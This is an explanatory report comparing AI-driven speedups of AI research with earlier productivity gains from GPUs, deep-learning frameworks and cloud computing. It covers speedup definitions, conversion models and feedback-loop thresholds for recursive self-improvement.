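# Whether modest AI research speedups differ from past tool-driven productivity gains

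## What a 1.5x or 2x research speedup measures

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, and the companies that do most of it now give a growing share of it to AI. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

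Developers and outside evaluators often summarize how much AI helps with AI research as a speedup multiple, such as 1.5x or 2x, meaning how many times faster something goes than it did before. Some safety policies treat a doubling as a warning sign, because better AI could do more research, which could in turn produce still better AI. Earlier tools also sped up AI research, including graphics processors (GPUs), deep-learning frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building neural networks) and cloud computing, but none of them set off runaway progress. Whether a 2x speedup from AI differs in kind from those gains depends largely on what has doubled. People use "speedup" for at least four quantities, and the same AI model can score 4x on one and 1.2x on another.

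### From an idea to a better model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI R&D into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Then they run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that need monitoring, and analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. A typical idea might be a new way to filter training data. A team tries it on a small model, then on a larger one, and if the gain holds up, uses it in the next big training run.

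Two inputs limit how much of this a company can do. One is labour, from people and increasingly from AI. The other is experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas, as distinct from the training compute that goes into the final run. Labour and experiment compute together make up the research effort. (AI labour needs computing power too, since somebody has to run the agents, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count that as a separate input.)

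Much of the output of AI research is software efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates of the recent pace. They put growth in software efficiency at roughly three- to fourfold a year, so the compute needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months. Because this growth compounds, a field that used to gain a factor of three each year would, at twice the speed, gain that factor every six months, or a factor of nine in a year.

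### Four quantities with one name

The time saved on a task is the easiest of the four to observe. It is how long the task takes without AI, divided by how long it takes with AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated it for seven of its own technical staff from 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, a coding agent. An AI judge guessed how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work. The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the staff. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, for three reasons. People give an agent the tasks it is good at and do the rest themselves. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets at most 2.5x overall. People also do things they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff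 member, such extras made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pieces of code.

Those extras complicate the measurement even when every task is timed perfectly. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents, which take one hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The engineer's old daily output would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.67x. But the engineer still spends half the day on code, and so makes four changes a day instead of less than one. This new output would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speedup of 3x. The value of the work rises by something in between, 2.24x if documents and code changes matter equally and each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. For anyone who divides their time sensibly,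 the gain in value is at least the speedup on the old tasks and at most the speedup on the new ones.

People's own reports show a similar gap. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Even the lower figures may be too high, because participants in an early 2025 METR experiment overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

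Labour uplift is the factor by which human researchers would have to work faster without AI to match what they achieve with it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt describes a company choosing between keeping its AI and giving it up to have all its employees do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Labour uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent. Hiring X times as many people would be worth much less, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. The share of code that AI writes does not measure labour uplift, because an AI that does 90% of the work may be far less useful than a staff who work ten times faster.

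Anthropic published a survey figure of 4x for its model Mythos Preview without making clear what the figure measured. Greenblatt, whose essay title refers to this figure, guessed with low confidence that the labour uplift was about 1.55x.

The remaining two quantities, software progress and overall progress, describe the research rather than the researchers. Software progress is the growth of software efficiency. Overall progress is the rate at which model capabilities rise from better software and more training compute together. Evaluators usually track overall progress with a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

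### Converting one speedup into another

Researchers who think and code twice as fast still wait for the same GPUs, so doubling labour does not double software progress. Greenblatt's model puts numbers on this:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

With these exponents, 1% more labour makes software progress about 0.55% faster, and 1% more experiment compute makes it about 0.45% faster. The exponents sum to one, so doubling both inputs would double the pace. Doubling only labour would increase the pace by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.5x.

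Overall progress speeds up even less than software progress, because a company also improves its models by using more compute to train them, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to software and one third to the growth of training compute. The overall speedup is therefore two thirds of the software speedup, plus one third for training compute, which keeps growing at the same rate. The table applies both steps. Its third column shows how much the middle result changes with the other labour exponents that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, 0.3 and 0.7.

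| Labour uplift | Software progress | Software progress with exponent 0.3 to 0.7 | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x to 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x to 2.6x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 1.6x to 3.2x | 2x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2x to 5x | 2.7x |

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, converts the top row the same way, from a labour uplift of 1.6x to overall progress of about 1.2x. A headline figure of 1.5x with no unit could therefore mean a labour uplift of 1.5x, which gives overall progress of less than 1.2x, or overall progress of 1.5x, which implies a labour uplift close to 2.8x.

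Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double overall progress range from about 4x to possibly 40x. Greenblatt's constants give 5.3x, but an exponent of 0.7 lowers that to 3.7x and an exponent of 0.3 raises it to about 21x. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speedup. Cotra thinks software progress must go two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which implies a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Greenblatt puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around 8x. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed with Mythos Preview, which would be about 40x if the company meant labour uplift. Greenblatt doubts that it did, or that the number could be right if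 so.

Both the constants and the form of the equation are open to dispute. In Greenblatt's version, extra labour always helps, but by less and less. Economists also use a more general form (constant elasticity of substitution, or CES) in which two inputs can be poor substitutes for each other. When they are, the amount of experiment compute limits how much extra labour can achieve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explores a variant that measures experiment compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number depends on the ratio of research compute to the compute of one frontier training run. If both grow equally fast, the company can run no more such experiments than before. More efficient algorithms do not help, since they scale both sides of the ratio equally, but getting better at predicting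 large results from small tests does. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments. So whether experiment compute is a bottleneck (a part of research that does not speed up and so limits the whole) depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones. Greenblatt leans towards the first form, at least while the inputs grow by less than about 30x.

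All these conversions describe the pace at one moment. Cotra points out that a company that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, so each further gain in software efficiency takes more work. The labour uplift would have to keep rising to hold overall progress at double the old rate. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that a company several months into such a period needs an uplift of about 10x.

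### Faster than what

A speedup multiple also depends on its baseline, which varies widely among published figures. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This figure measures the gain from one AI model to a later one and leaves out any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI.

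The survey of technical workers also shows that the multiplier depends on the baseline. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI made the value of their work 1.3x what it would have been without AI in March 2025, and 2x in March 2026. Measured against March 2025 instead, the 2026 figure would be only about 1.5x.

A speedup in overall progress is measured against an earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025. Researchers were already using AI for some of those months, so the doubling is in addition to any speedup AI gave them then. The estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models,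 as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Anthropic's policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. According to Todd, Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, believes that capabilities began to rise more quickly in early 2024. Using 2022 or 2023 as the baseline instead of the fastest period would give a larger multiple from the same recent data, and some of the excess would have nothing to do with AI doing research.

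The same care applies to older tools. A framework that halves the time it takes to write a model saves time on a task and affects software progress through the labour term. A faster chip affects it through the compute term. In Greenblatt's model, ten times the experiment compute with the same staff would make software progress about 2.8x as fast. The chip would also make training runs cheaper, which separately raises overall progress. "GPUs made training ten times faster" and "AI makes coding ten times faster" therefore describe speedups to different inputs. Comparing them requires converting both into software progress or overall progress, against a baseline that treats them alike.

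### Three possible answers

Experts disagree about how fast and how far the automation of AI research will go, according to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. There are three positions on whether modest research speedups differ in kind from the productivity gains that past tools brought.

The most deflationary interpretation is that the speedup is ordinary tooling. AI takes over coding and some of the analysis, much as software frameworks took over earlier chores. Research speeds up once and then stays at the faster pace, because experiment compute and human judgement remain as scarce as before. A 2x speedup from AI would then warrant no more alarm than a 2x speedup from GPUs, provided both figures measure the same quantity.

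Others think AI speedups differ in kind from past productivity gains, because the research improves the tool itself. Cotra expects, as a default, that researchers will speed up more and more as models get better. If so, the size of today's doubling would be a poor guide to later speedups.

Cunningham and colleagues combine parts of both views. They argue that most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some degree, that AI has done so for a long time, and that the strength of the feedback is what matters. Below a critical strength, progress slows down unless people and compute keep increasing. Above it, progress keeps speeding up even if both stay fixed. AI would therefore be continuous with past tools until its feedback passed that critical strength. If this is right, the size of a speedup does not show whether AI has passed that point, and a 1.3x speedup with strong feedback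 could matter more than a 3x speedup with weak feedback.

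## How much GPUs, deep-learning frameworks and cloud computing sped up AI research

Published speedups for GPUs range from 2.5x to more than 70x, larger than a 1.5x or 2x speedup from AI, but most of the older figures measure how long a computer takes to finish a fixed calculation. Very few measure how fast anyone did research, and for cloud computing even figures on calculation speed are scarce.

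### GPUs cut training runs from weeks to days

A computer trains a neural network by running examples through it, calculating how to change each of the network's weights (adjustable numbers, also called parameters) to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the individual multiplications can be done in any order or all at once. In the late 2000s, an ordinary processor (CPU) had two or four cores, while a graphics card had more than a hundred simpler ones because drawing a picture also requires doing the same calculation for many pixels at once.

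Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use those cores for anything else had to translate their calculations into drawing operations. Neural networks ran only modestly faster that way, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). In 2007 the chipmaker NVIDIA released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language close to C.

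In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Training could take weeks on a CPU, so researchers kept their networks small. The published examples the team looked up had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and the team wanted 100 million. The table shows how long it took to train one layer on a million examples.

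| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13x |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16x |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68x |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73x |

The speedup rises with the size of the layer because larger grids keep more of the cores busy. The GPU was only about ten times as fast in a design that split the work into many small grids, and 5 to 15 times as fast on sparse coding, a different learning method. Copying data onto the card was so slow that when the team multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 grids, the arithmetic took up 0.5% of the time. They had to reorganize the algorithms to keep the weights on the card throughout. After that, a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

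Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to train plain networks with backpropagation, a method that was already decades old. They tested the networks on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The GPU ran the training steps 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. On a CPU, that training run would have taken about six months, and they probably would not have started it. As with METR's engineer, the 40x applies to work that people took up because of the tool, and it overstates the gain on the work they were doing before.

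The MNIST record also came mostly from more computing power. The training method was old, and slightly deforming the training images was an idea from earlier work. The GPU increased training compute, while software efficiency stayed roughly the same.

The best-known early GPU result is an image-classification network that won wide attention in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes the network, which had 60 million weights and was trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. On new photographs, the right category was missing from its top five guesses 17% of the time, a considerably lower error rate than that of earlier systems. This headline result does not include a speedup. Much of the network's effect on the field probably came from the people and money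 that moved into deep learning afterwards, which a benchmark of training time cannot measure.

Some of the gain was in cost. Google researchers had trained a network with over a billion weights in a few days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. This would have saved little time for a Google researcher who already had 1,000 machines, but it made the experiment possible for most other researchers, who could not have afforded it before.

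The GPU's measured advantage depends heavily on the CPU code it is compared with. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the same model of graphics card against an Intel Core i7 on a range of highly parallel computations. After they tuned the code for both chips, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. They all worked at Intel, which sells CPUs, and the average covers many computations besides neural networks. But their objection has some force, because Cireşan and colleagues mention CPU instructions that could in theory make training on the CPU up to four times as fast. If their baseline didn't use these instructions, a fairer comparison might have given a speedup of 10x instead of 40x. The figures from Raina and colleagues are harder to dismiss because their CPU baseline for deep belief networks used a highly optimized library, though on only two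 cores.

None of this measures how much faster the research went. Greenblatt's model, which uses an exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute, gives a rough estimate. If every experiment had moved to GPUs at once, a 2.5x gain in computing speed would have made software progress 1.5x as fast, and a 40x gain would have made it 5.3x as fast. The true figure could lie outside that range, because Greenblatt chose the exponent for AI companies of the 2020s and is less sure of the model for gains as large as 40x. Researchers also moved to GPUs over several years, so the gain would have come gradually.

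### Training compute began to grow about 3.7 times as fast

The clearest change in the historical record is in training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone AI systems, the earliest from the 1950s, and estimated how much computation went into training each one. Before 2010 the amount doubled every 21.3 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months. The ratio of the two growth rates is

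$$\frac{21.3}{5.7} \approx 3.7$$

Growth in training compute rose from a factor of about 1.5 a year to about 4.3 a year.

The ratio is less precise than it looks, since only 19 of the systems date from before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 17 to 29.3 months for the earlier doubling time and 4.3 to 9 months for the later one. The extremes of those ranges give ratios from about 1.9 to 6.8. The later figure also excludes 16 models, starting with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries. Compute for those models doubled every 9.9 months, only about 2.2 times as fast as the old trend. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether these models form a separate group.

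GPUs can explain only part of this change. A one-off 40x jump in speed amounts to 5.3 doublings. After 2010, training compute gained about 1.5 more doublings a year than under the old trend, so the jump would account for three and a half years of the extra growth. The faster trend lasted at least twelve years, so something else had to keep pushing compute up after the switch to GPUs was over. Developers could buy newer chips, use more of them and train for longer, all of which cost money. Sevilla and colleagues link the faster growth to the popularity of deep learning, and the very large models to the training budgets of big companies. GPUs may well have made that spending worthwhile, but the trend in total compute can't be used to separate their direct effect from the effect of any spending they prompted.

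Training compute is an input to AI progress, and Greenblatt's split allows a rough guess at how much its faster growth sped up progress overall. If training compute now accounts for a third of overall progress, growth 3.7 times slower would reduce that contribution to about 9% of today's overall pace, and overall progress would run at about 76% of its present speed. Going from the slow trend to the fast one would therefore have sped up overall progress by about 1.3x, with software progress held constant. This estimate too applies present-day weights to an earlier period, and it leaves out any software progress that came from having more compute for experiments.

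### Frameworks saved labour that nobody timed

In the 2000s, a researcher usually had to do two things before testing a new network design. The first was to derive a formula for the gradient, which training requires and which measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The second was to write code that ran fast, which on a GPU meant writing CUDA. Raina et al. and Cireşan et al. wrote their CUDA code by hand.

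Deep-learning frameworks took over both. The researcher writes down how the network gets from its inputs to an error, and the framework stores this as a chain of simple operations. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, multiplies it by an input $x$ to get $y$, and then computes the error $(y-t)^2$ from the correct answer $t$. The framework has a built-in rule for the derivative of each operation. Working backwards from the error, it gets $2(y-t)$ for the squaring step and $x$ for the multiplication, and multiplies them:

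$$\frac{d\,\text{error}}{dw} = 2(y-t)\,x$$

The same procedure, known as automatic differentiation, works for millions of weights. When the researcher changes the design, the framework redoes the calculus. It also includes fast GPU code for common operations, so researchers don't have to rewrite it for each project.

Theano, developed at the Université de Montréal from 2008, was one of the first widely used systems of this kind. In *Theano*, Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues (2010) show how a single line of code produces all the gradients of a small model. Theano could generate code for either a CPU or a GPU from the same model description, and it had GPU versions of roughly 90% of its operations on single-precision numbers.

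In the paper's benchmarks, Theano was faster than every rival tested on complete networks. When training a small network on a CPU, it was 1.6 times as fast as MATLAB, 1.8 times as fast as the numerical library NumPy and 7.5 times as fast as Torch 5, another machine-learning library. Moving Theano to a GPU multiplied its speed by 5.8. The paper's largest figure, 44x, is the product of the last two and compares Theano on a GPU with Torch 5 on a CPU, so much of that speedup comes from the chip. The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU was limited to a single thread and had to use more digits in every calculation. For a convolutional network, the type used for images, Theano was 2.2 times as fast as its best rival on a CPU, and moving Theano to a GPU raised that to 10.7 times.

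Leads like these did not last. Another paper by Theano's developers, *Theano: new features and speed improvements* (2012), reports that Torch 7, the successor to Torch 5, beat Theano on the same benchmarks a year later. Differences between mature frameworks are smaller. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) cites one comparison in which training took about 25% less time in PyTorch than in TensorFlow, a 1.3x speedup.

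All these benchmark figures measure only computer time. A framework's main benefit is presumably that it saves researchers time on derivations and debugging, which would count towards labour uplift. An experiment like METR's, with researchers randomly assigned to work with or without a framework, would have measured this saving directly, but there seems to be no such experiment from the period.

Economists have looked for effects of the release of deep-learning frameworks. Google had been developing TensorFlow since 2011 and made it free to use and modify in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in 2016, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). Fortune (2015) reported that Google said it wanted, in part, to help people exchange ideas faster by sharing working code as well as papers. By 2022, more than 3,000 new publications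 a month mentioned TensorFlow or its companion library Keras, according to TensorFlow's *Bringing machine learning to every developer's toolbox* (2022). That count measures adoption rather than faster research, since many of those papers would presumably have appeared anyway, using another framework.

Comparing the number of papers before and after 2015 would have the same weakness. In discussing the arrival of deep learning, *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) explains that nobody can observe what the field would have done without it, and that the number of papers was also changing for other reasons.

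*Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) comes closest to a causal estimate. Hardly anyone had expected Google to give TensorFlow away, so its release works as a natural experiment. Rock used LinkedIn data on more than 180 million jobs to identify companies that already employed people with AI skills. He then compared the change in their market value after the release with the change at companies less exposed to those skills. The number of people listing AI skills rose quickly. Among companies well placed to use AI, each additional 1% of exposure to those skills was associated with a gain of about $11 million in market value. But changes in AI skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain changes in how productively the same companies generated revenue. Rock interprets the gain in market value as a sign that investors expected AI talent to become cheaper, which made the companies' existing data and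 know-how worth more.

The best evidence on TensorFlow comes from a study of the supply of people and investors' expectations, which does not measure research output or software progress. Extra people do add to research effort, but less than proportionally. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) examines a later event, when Meta gave up control of PyTorch, but it measures how much other companies contributed to the framework. No study appears to estimate how much the release of either framework sped up AI research.

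Frameworks may also have changed which ideas researchers tried. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer named Brian argues that research concentrates on operations that already have fast GPU code and relatively neglects others. A new idea can do poorly in early tests just because nobody has written fast code for it. If so, frameworks greatly speed up work that resembles existing work but speed up unusual work less, and a benchmark of standard networks would not measure the difference.

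### Cloud computing let people rent machines by the hour

A research group that owns its servers has to either pay for machines that sit idle or wait in a queue when everyone wants them. Before Amazon launched its web services in 2006, nobody could easily rent computing power in small amounts and scale up later, according to *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2017). At a flat hourly rate, running a hundred independent one-hour tests on a hundred rented machines costs the same as running them on one, but takes one hour instead of a hundred.

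In this example, the researcher waits a hundredth as long, but experiment compute does not rise. The gain also disappears when each test depends on the result of the last, and it is hard to get for a single large training run because the machines must constantly exchange data. Coates and colleagues report that a GPU could compute the changes to a network's weights in milliseconds per image, but sending those changes to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight seconds. They needed special high-speed connections, which a group renting general-purpose machines might not have had.

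The main evidence that cloud computing made experiments cheaper comes from start-ups, where an experiment is a business trial, such as launching a product to see whether anyone wants it. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that when starting a business became cheaper, investors began to put small sums into many more companies, with less oversight, and to abandon more of them after the first results came in. Cheap computing probably encouraged AI researchers to test more ideas that were unlikely to work, but the study does not cover AI researchers.

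Some evidence also suggests that renting computing power did not put everyone on an equal footing. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology firms and the 50 top-ranked universities became more prominent at the major AI conferences after 2012, when cloud services had been available for six years. They worry that unequal access to computing power gives these institutions an advantage. The gap might have been even wider without the cloud, but the study does not measure this. For cloud computing, there is a plausible mechanism and a measured effect in a neighbouring field, but no estimate of how many times faster it made AI research.

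### No visible bend in software efficiency

If the three tools made researchers more productive, software efficiency should have improved faster. Faster chips and code do not raise software efficiency directly, because training still needs the same number of calculations. The tools could raise it only by letting researchers test more or better ideas.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) provides the longest series for language models. It uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8x improvement a year. GPUs were already spreading through the field when the series begins, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. TensorFlow and PyTorch were released during the period, but a single average cannot show whether the pace changed when they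 arrived.

Later estimates don't show an obvious change either. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the fall in GPT-2's training compute implies a halving about every nine months. The other recent estimates give six to eight months, but they come from different methods, so their gap from the older figure may not reflect a real change. All these estimates are too rough to reveal a modest speedup. The 95% confidence interval from Ho and colleagues runs from five to 14 months per halving, or from about 5.3x to 1.8x a year, so a tool that made software progress 1.5x as fast could go undetected.

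Even if software progress held steady while computing power and frameworks improved enormously, the tools may have helped to sustain it. Easy ideas run out, so progress might have slowed without better tools and more people. Alternatively, the tools may have made little difference because ideas or judgement were the scarce input. The available data cannot be used to determine which explanation is right, because that would require knowing how fast the field would have moved without the tools.

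Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement of language models over the period they studied. The faster growth of training compute is therefore the best candidate for a lasting effect of the GPU era on overall progress. It is also the only change in this history with measurements from both before and after it, and it depended on companies continuing to spend more.

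Nobody has measured how much any of the three tools sped up overall progress, so there is no measurement to support the argument that AI research has already doubled in speed once or twice without incident. GPUs may have raised the pace of software progress by half, or they may have more than doubled it. A safer version of the argument is that training became tens of times faster on some tasks and the compute used for new models began to grow several times as fast, while progress still depended on people to have the ideas and on companies to pay for the chips.

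## One-time gains and gains that feed back

The switch to GPUs could account for only a few years of faster growth in training compute, and tools that make researchers more productive have a similarly temporary effect. A tool that doubles research effort once speeds up software progress for a while, but the field then reaches the harder ideas sooner and progress slows again. For the faster pace to last, research effort has to keep growing faster than it used to. The extra growth can come from outside, when companies hire more people and buy more chips, or from the research itself, when better AI does more of the work. A standard model from the economics of innovation quantifies both cases.

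### A model in which ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to describe technology across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to particular fields, including software. Applied to AI, it relates the growth rate of software efficiency, $A$, to research effort, $R$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

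The left side is the proportional growth of $A$, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the pace rises when more research happens at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, the same doubling makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems are hard to split up. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the pace that a given research effort achieves.

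Steady progress therefore takes more and more research effort. If $R$ grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Economists call this ratio the return to research, or $r$. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 for AI, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

### Why a one-time gain fades

Suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and research effort triples every year. With these exponents, the amount added to $A$ each day is proportional to research effort. If $A$ starts at 1, it rises by 2 in the first year, to 3, and by 6 in the second, to 9.

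Suppose a new tool doubles research effort overnight, and effort keeps tripling every year from that higher level. The yearly increases double to 4 and 12, so $A$ reaches 5 after one year and 17 after two. On the first day, software efficiency grows twice as fast as before. A year later, the field still adds twice as much per day as it would have without the tool, but to an $A$ of 5 instead of 3. The growth rate is then $2 \times 3/5$, or 1.2 times the rate without the tool. After two years it is $2 \times 9/17$, or 1.06 times.

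The speedup has almost vanished by then, although researchers still get twice as much done as they would without the tool. Software efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been. In a field that triples its software efficiency every year, one doubling takes about 7.6 months, so the tool brings later results forward by that much and has no further effect on the pace.

(In Greenblatt's model, with experiment compute unchanged, doubling research effort would take a labour uplift of about 3.5x.)

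How fast the gain fades depends on $\beta$, which nobody knows precisely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 0.32, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. At the default, a tool that initially doubled the pace of progress would still speed it up about 1.5x after one year and 1.3x after two, and the eventual head start would be nearly two years. Anyone measuring the pace over a year or two could easily mistake a one-time gain for a lasting one.

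A succession of one-time gains can also look like feedback. If a new tool doubled research effort every year, on top of the usual tripling, effort would grow sixfold a year. With a return to research of 1, software efficiency would eventually grow sixfold a year too, about 1.6 times the old growth rate. The faster pace would last as long as new tools kept arriving, even if none helped to create the next. Better chips and code libraries may already have been part of the ordinary growth in research effort. Together with the fading of one-time gains, that might explain why no single tool left a visible bend in the software efficiency trend.

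### Adding the feedback loop

With AI, research effort itself depends partly on software efficiency, because more efficient training produces more capable models and those models do some of the research. Let $H$ stand for the inputs from outside the loop, which are human labour and experiment compute. Let $s$ be the percentage rise in research effort that results from a 1% rise in software efficiency. Research effort is then $R = H A^{s}$, and the growth equation becomes

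$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, H^{\lambda} A^{\lambda s - \beta}$$

As $A$ rises, AI's growing contribution pushes the pace up (the $\lambda s$ in the exponent) and harder ideas pull it down (the $-\beta$). If $\lambda s$ is larger than $\beta$, the pace rises with $A$ even when $H$ stays fixed. Dividing by $\beta$ turns this into a condition on the loop gain, $L$:

$$L = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times s > 1$$

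A loop gain of 0.5 means that a 1% improvement in software efficiency eventually leads to another 0.5%, which leads to 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. With a loop gain above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and progress keeps speeding up with people and compute held fixed, which is self-sustaining acceleration. For a framework such as PyTorch, $s$ is probably close to zero, because a more efficient way of training language models does not increase the time the framework saves researchers.

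Cunningham and colleagues break $s$ into two links, so that the loop gain is the product of three quantities:

$$L = \text{return to research} \times \text{response of effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to efficiency}$$

A low value for any of the three quantities lowers the loop gain. For example, an AI could write excellent code and still contribute little to the loop gain if research effort depended mainly on experiment compute. The quantities can also change over time, so a loop gain above 1 today does not guarantee acceleration next year.

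### How strong the loop was in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the middle link would have to be. They could measure the last link best. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, each tripling of training compute goes with about seven more points on the ECI. They assume that tripling software efficiency is worth as much as tripling training compute, so it also adds about seven points. With a return to research of 1, the next tripling of efficiency requires three times the research effort. The loop gain therefore reaches 1 if seven extra ECI points are enough to triple research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

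For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research effort by 15%.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how much research effort rose, so they made a rough estimate from the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift on engineering tasks. Going from no uplift to 4x over 16 points is a rise of about 9% per point, which gives a loop gain of about 0.56. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12.

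Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were a true labour uplift, research effort would rise only 2.1x in Greenblatt's model, and the loop gain would be about 0.3. Greenblatt's own guess of a 1.55x labour uplift would give a loop gain of about 0.1. The comparison also mixes models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

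Research spending provides another check. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, an input that takes 20% of the budget should raise research effort by about 0.2% for each 1% increase in that input. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older Epoch AI work that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. At 20% of the budget, each point would add only 3% to 6% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI. No company publishes that share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This check is also weak, because the older estimates come from studies of different tasks and earlier models.

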